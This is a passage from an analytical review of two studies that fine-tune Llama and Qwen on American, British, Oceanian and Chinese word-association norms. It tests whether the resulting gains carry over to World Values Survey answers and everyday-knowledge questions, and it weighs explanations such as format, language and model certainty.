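Dai and colleagues tested what the matrices contribute by also training the models without them and by running the full version with other groups' matrices.

| Test | Untrained | Trained, no matrix | Another group's matrix | Own matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, American, *K* = 3 | 12.4% | 36.3% | 36.2–36.3% | 38.1% |
| Llama, American, *K* = 20 | 42.5% | 76.1% | 76.1–76.2% | 80.1% |
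| Llama, Chinese, *K* = 20 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen, American, *K* = 20 | 35.9% | 68.3% | 68.8–68.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen, Chinese, *K* = 3 | 8.6% | 21.5% | 19.3–19.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese, *K* = 20 | 24.1% | 44.3% | 44.5–44.6% | 58.8% |

On American cues at *K* = 3, Llama made 93% of its gain without a matrix, and using another culture's matrix worked about as well as using none. Most of what it learned must then be the task itself, or associations that English speakers share.

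The Chinese matrix added 14 points to Qwen's Chinese score at *K* = 20 but almost nothing at *K* = 3, so it seems to have helped Qwen find the less common Chinese responses rather than the strongest ones. But it was also the only matrix trained on Chinese text. It may have learned which kinds of word suit a Chinese list, which the three English matrices could not have learned. Separating the effect of culture from that of language would take a second group of Chinese speakers, such as people in Singapore or Taiwan.

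The three English-speaking groups provide a fairer comparison because they share a language. At *K* = 20, a group's own matrix added 2.9 to 4.0 points for Llama and 1.5 to 5.6 for Qwen, compared with no matrix. This is some evidence of culture-specific learning, but the smaller gains may be noise. The paper's two tables also show different scores for the same test of Qwen on American responses, 72.1% and 73.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

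The results for the wrong matrices are also strangely uniform. If Americans and Britons have the same candidate words, the British matrix gives both groups the same ranking for each cue. That matrix raised Llama's British score by 3.0 points but its American score by only 0.1. American and British responses overlap, so a change that helps one group's score should usually change the other's too. Gains and losses in the American score may have cancelled out, or the groups may have had different candidate lists.

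### From associations to values and everyday knowledge

Dai and colleagues then tested CultureSteer on questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries. The table compares the changes in those scores with the gains in associations, all in percentage points. For Oceania, the WVS scores use Australian answers, and BLEnD has no data.

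| Group | Llama: associations | Llama: WVS | Llama: BLEnD | Qwen: associations | Qwen: WVS | Qwen: BLEnD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | +37.6 | −2.5 | +4.2 | +36.2 | +3.8 | +6.2 |
| United Kingdom | +26.0 | +2.2 | +5.7 | +27.6 | +3.2 | +5.0 |
| Oceania | +25.1 | +1.9 | – | +23.8 | +5.7 | – |
| China | +9.5 | +4.0 | +6.3 | +34.7 | +2.1 | +3.7 |

Thirteen of the fourteen scores rose, and the other, Llama's score for American values, fell from 53.6 to 51.1. Dai and colleagues conclude that reducing bias in associations lays a foundation for "broader cultural competence".

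If better associations caused the other gains, the groups whose associations improved most should tend to gain most elsewhere. Llama showed nearly the opposite. Its American associations improved most, but its American values got worse. Its Chinese associations improved least, and its Chinese values improved most. In Qwen, Oceania had the smallest gain in associations and the largest in values. Four groups are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the proposed explanation.

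Both tests also lack results for a model trained without a matrix or steered with the wrong one. The gains on BLEnD are similar for all the cultures, as one would expect if the base models had simply become better at answering questions. The training used only about 600 cues, mostly basic words such as *fox* and *brick*, so it is very unlikely to have taught the models many facts about British or Chinese life.

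If associations and values are closely linked, training a model on survey answers should also improve its associations. Dai and colleagues compared CultureSteer with two methods that train on survey answers. SimLLMCultureDist raised both models' association scores for all four groups at *K* = 20, but CultureLLM lowered them all and reduced Llama's Chinese score from 24% to 1%. The CultureLLM training probably disrupted how Llama continues the test sentence, rather than removing nearly all its knowledge of Chinese associations. That would suggest these scores can depend heavily on format.

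### Training on lists and on ranks

Liu and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of the same two models and far more cues, taken from the full American and Mandarin norms. They trained separate models on each set and kept 10% of the cues for testing.

The researchers compared two kinds of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model sees a cue word and learns to write people's responses, starting with the most common. The list for *mosquito* begins with *bite*, *bug*, *itch* and *buzz*, while *camping*, *africa* and "huge in canada" appear much further down.

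The other kind is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries a task, receives a score and adjusts to score higher. Here the task was to rank ten responses to a cue from strongest to weakest. Liu and colleagues had first tried multiple-choice questions, which the untrained models answered almost perfectly, and free writing, which was so hard that the models rarely earned a useful reward. The reward for ranking was Spearman's correlation with the human order, which for ten words without ties is

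reward = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences in rank) ÷ 990

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a reversed one −1. Swapping the first and second words lowers the score by 0.012, the same as swapping the ninth and tenth. The reward therefore gives no extra weight to the strong associations, even though the order of the weak ones is partly due to chance. In the published example for *dislike*, *orange* is second and *gas* is tenth, which may reflect only a few people's answers.

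This may be why the models learned little from ranking. The correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.27 for Llama on the American norms and from 0.21 to 0.23 on the Mandarin ones. Qwen's rose from 0.29 to 0.32 on both. Training on lists had a much larger effect on precision@5, the overlap between the model's top five words and people's:

| Norms | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
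| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Mandarin | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Before training, Llama did better than Qwen on the American norms but much worse on the Mandarin ones. After training, the two were level on the Mandarin norms. Liu and colleagues attribute Qwen's initial advantage in Mandarin to its stronger Chinese, so Llama's large gain could be partly due to an improvement in its Chinese.

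### Pleasant, stirring and concrete words

A model can miss people's exact words and still give words with a similar feel. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the responses' valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how stirring it is) and concreteness (how far people can experience what it names through the senses). For each cue, they took the median published rating of ten responses. The table shows the effect of training on lists.

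| Norms and rating | People | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American, valence | 5.51 | 5.40 | 5.54 | 5.34 | 5.48 |
| American, arousal | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.21 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| American, concreteness | 3.64 | 3.38 | 3.58 | 3.37 | 3.54 |
| Mandarin, valence | 5.39 | 5.34 | 5.43 | 5.35 | 5.41 |
| Mandarin, arousal | 5.38 | 5.26 | 5.41 | 5.23 | 5.37 |
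| Mandarin, concreteness | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.58 | 3.39 | 3.52 |

After training, neither model's associations differed significantly in valence from people's in either language. For *Halloween*, for example, Americans give pleasant words such as *candy* and *party*. Llama gave *monster* and *skeleton* before training, and *holiday* and *kid* afterwards.

After training, the arousal of the models' responses also came to match people's in Mandarin but not in English, where Llama's had matched before training. Concreteness rose in every case but stayed below people's. For example, people respond to *emotions* with *tears* as well as *feelings*, while the models mostly give abstract words. The Mandarin concreteness figures are less certain because more than half of the models' responses had no rating.

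These results show that the trained models' associations became more human in some respects. They are weaker evidence of cultural learning, because Liu and colleagues did not test whether the models trained on American associations had become less like Chinese people.

### Survey answers after association training

For values, Liu and colleagues used 221 WVS questions and recorded the probability that a model gave each answer option. They measured the distance between these probabilities and the shares of people who chose each option:

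distance = √(½ × sum of *p* ln(*p* ÷ *m*) + ½ × sum of *q* ln(*q* ÷ *m*))

For each option, *p* is the share of people who chose it, *q* is the probability the model gave it, and *m* is the average of the two. The distance is zero when *p* and *q* are equal for every option. In China, 12% of respondents said they believe in heaven. Before training on lists of Mandarin associations, Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 71%, and the distance between its answers and the respondents' was 0.44. After training, the probability was 18% and the distance was 0.06.

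The table shows the average distances. The American-trained models answered in English and the Mandarin-trained ones in Chinese.

| Comparison | Llama, untrained | Llama, lists | Llama, ranks | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, lists | Qwen, ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americans | 0.324 | 0.392 | 0.288 | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.353 |
| Chinese people | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.334 | 0.415 | 0.325 | 0.374 |

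Training reduced the distance between the models' survey answers and people's in seven of eight cases. For China, the best trained model had a distance of 0.325, about the same as untrained models nine or ten times its size (0.328 and 0.333). The exception was Llama trained on American lists, which wrote more American associations than before, but its survey answers moved further from Americans', as they had in Dai and colleagues' study.

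The American gains are also smaller and less certain. On a second measure, which accounts for how far apart the options are on a scale, all four Chinese improvements are statistically significant, but none of the American ones are. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the models had already seen a lot of English, or because American culture is more varied and so harder to match.

Larger changes in associations did not come with larger changes in values. Training on Mandarin ranks barely improved Llama's ranking but produced its largest move towards Chinese survey answers. Training on lists greatly changed its Mandarin associations but moved its survey answers much less. Ranking and list-writing are different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that new associations cause new values.

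One alternative explanation is that training made the models less certain. Suppose people split 60% to 40% on a question and a model gives the majority answer a probability of 97%. If training lowers that to 80%, the model's distance from their answers falls from 0.34 to 0.16. Its distance from a country where only 40% choose that answer also falls, from 0.47 to 0.29. Untrained Llama often gave one option a probability above 90%, so a general loss of confidence could have brought it closer to many countries at once.

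### The fifty most divisive questions

Comparing a model with people from both countries helps to rule this out. Liu and colleagues took the 50 questions on which Americans and Chinese people differ most, and counted how many of each model's answers were closer to Chinese people's answers than to Americans'. After training on Mandarin lists, Qwen's count rose from 13 to 25 and Llama's from 20 to 24.

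Some individual answers changed a lot after training. When asked to choose between freedom and equality, 77% of Americans choose freedom, compared with 34% of Chinese people. Qwen's probability of choosing freedom fell from 83% to 33%, while Llama's fell only from 93% to 83%.

But 25 out of 50 is also what we would expect from a model whose answers were unrelated to either country, so we can't tell from the count alone whether Qwen acquired Chinese values or only lost an American lean. Its answers also moved closer to Chinese answers, which makes the first more likely. The starting points are surprising too, because untrained Llama leaned towards China on more of these questions than untrained Qwen did, the reverse of the overall result.

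An appendix reports the same comparison in English for models trained on American lists. Llama's American-leaning answers rose from 31 to 36, while Qwen's fell from 30 to 26. But Llama's average distance from Americans increased, and Qwen's decreased. A model can become more American by one measure and less American by the other. If Llama became more certain of the typical American answer, it would lean American more often but be further from a population in which many people disagree.

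Mandarin training improved Qwen's results on religion, ethics, security, political participation and social trust, but made them slightly worse on economic values and corruption, which had only six and nine questions respectively.

Liu and colleagues link the religious answers to word associations, noting that Chinese people respond to *death* with words for reincarnation and new life. Those associations should make belief in life after death more likely, but Qwen's probability for it fell from 90% to 36%, so the associations can't explain the drop. The drop did bring Qwen closer to Chinese respondents, 12% of whom hold the belief.

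### Better format, better Chinese or Chinese values?

Neither study can fully separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues did not test how training on one culture affects answers about others. Their appendices compare each model's answers with answers from both countries, but no American-trained model was surveyed in Chinese, and no Mandarin-trained model in English.

Those two missing tests would help explain the effect. If a model had learned Chinese values from Mandarin associations, its answers in English should also move closer to Chinese people's. If it had mainly improved its Chinese, the effect should appear only in Chinese. If practice at the task were enough, training on American associations should also move a model's answers in Chinese closer to Chinese people's.

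Even these tests would leave some doubt, because a Chinese dataset differs from an English one in more than culture. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models* (2026) examines fine-tuning on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data, and finds that the effects of properties such as lexical variety depend on the language and the model. The survey instructions also differed. The English version described the model as part of a representative sample of people in the United States, while the Chinese version described a study of local governance and named no country.

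Narrow training can plausibly change a model's values. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The models' views on topics such as criminal justice and the environment then moved in the same political direction as the economics answers. Training on musical tastes also shifted political views. But those answers express coherent preferences, while an association list mixes the responses of many people who may agree on little.

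Association studies can learn more from the study's design than from its result. The left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced datasets all used the same questions, so differences between the trained models could not come from topic or language. When asked leading questions meant to draw out hard-left views, even the right-leaning model gave more extreme answers than before training, scoring 0.31 instead of 0.11. Without the right-leaning dataset, a researcher could mistake such a side effect for the effect of left-wing content.

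An equivalent experiment would train three copies of a model on the same English cues, one with American responses, one with British responses and one with a mixture. Using equal numbers of respondents would keep the American lists from being more reliable than the British ones. If the first two copies then moved towards different countries' survey answers, the format and language of the training data could not explain the difference.

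Researchers could also trace a changed answer back to the training examples that influenced it. Choenni and Lauscher (2024) used this approach in *The Echoes of Multilinguality* to look for the examples and languages behind shifts in models' cultural values. Applied to Qwen, it could show whether training on responses to *death* influenced the model's answers about heaven.

### Lessons from training on surveys

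Training directly on survey answers doesn't test transfer from word associations, but it shows how a better score can mislead. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuning on World Values Survey data raised the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B from 38% to 53%, about the same as always giving each question's most common answer. A 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama rose from 50% to 58%, but its answers became less varied, falling from 64% of the human spread to 50% overall and to only 11% for Nigeria.

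da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, applied CultureLLM's approach to six newer open models, using survey answers from Mexico or Germany. The Mexican training moved the models' average answers towards Mexicans', but the German training moved them away from Germans'. Neither improved the models' picture of which groups within the country resemble one another. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also describes a trade-off between fitting particular cultures and preserving the differences between them.

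Adding richer material to survey data may help. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Surveys to Narratives* that training only on the World Values Survey can make cultures' norms more alike and interfere with factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia descriptions of cultures and everyday scenarios made the cultures more distinct. Training on association norms might also do this, but the two association studies did not test whether their models preserved differences between groups within a country. Liu and colleagues' distance measure does account for disagreement on each question, so it is harder for a model to improve its score by always giving the majority's answer.

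### The risk of reinforcing stereotypes

Liu and colleagues caution that this kind of training could reinforce stereotypes and amplify existing biases. The norms record what comes to people's minds, including associations they might reject on reflection. In the Mandarin training example for *prison guard*, the responses include words for fierce, violence and abuse. Training on this list gives a model no information about whether these common associations describe prison guards fairly.

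They still argue that a model suited to its context does less harm than one that applies the norms of the English-speaking majority everywhere. They recommend storing each culture's training as a separate add-on, using it only in the setting it was made for, and using the original model elsewhere. They also suggest letting users opt in and adding a check for stereotyped output, but tested neither safeguard.
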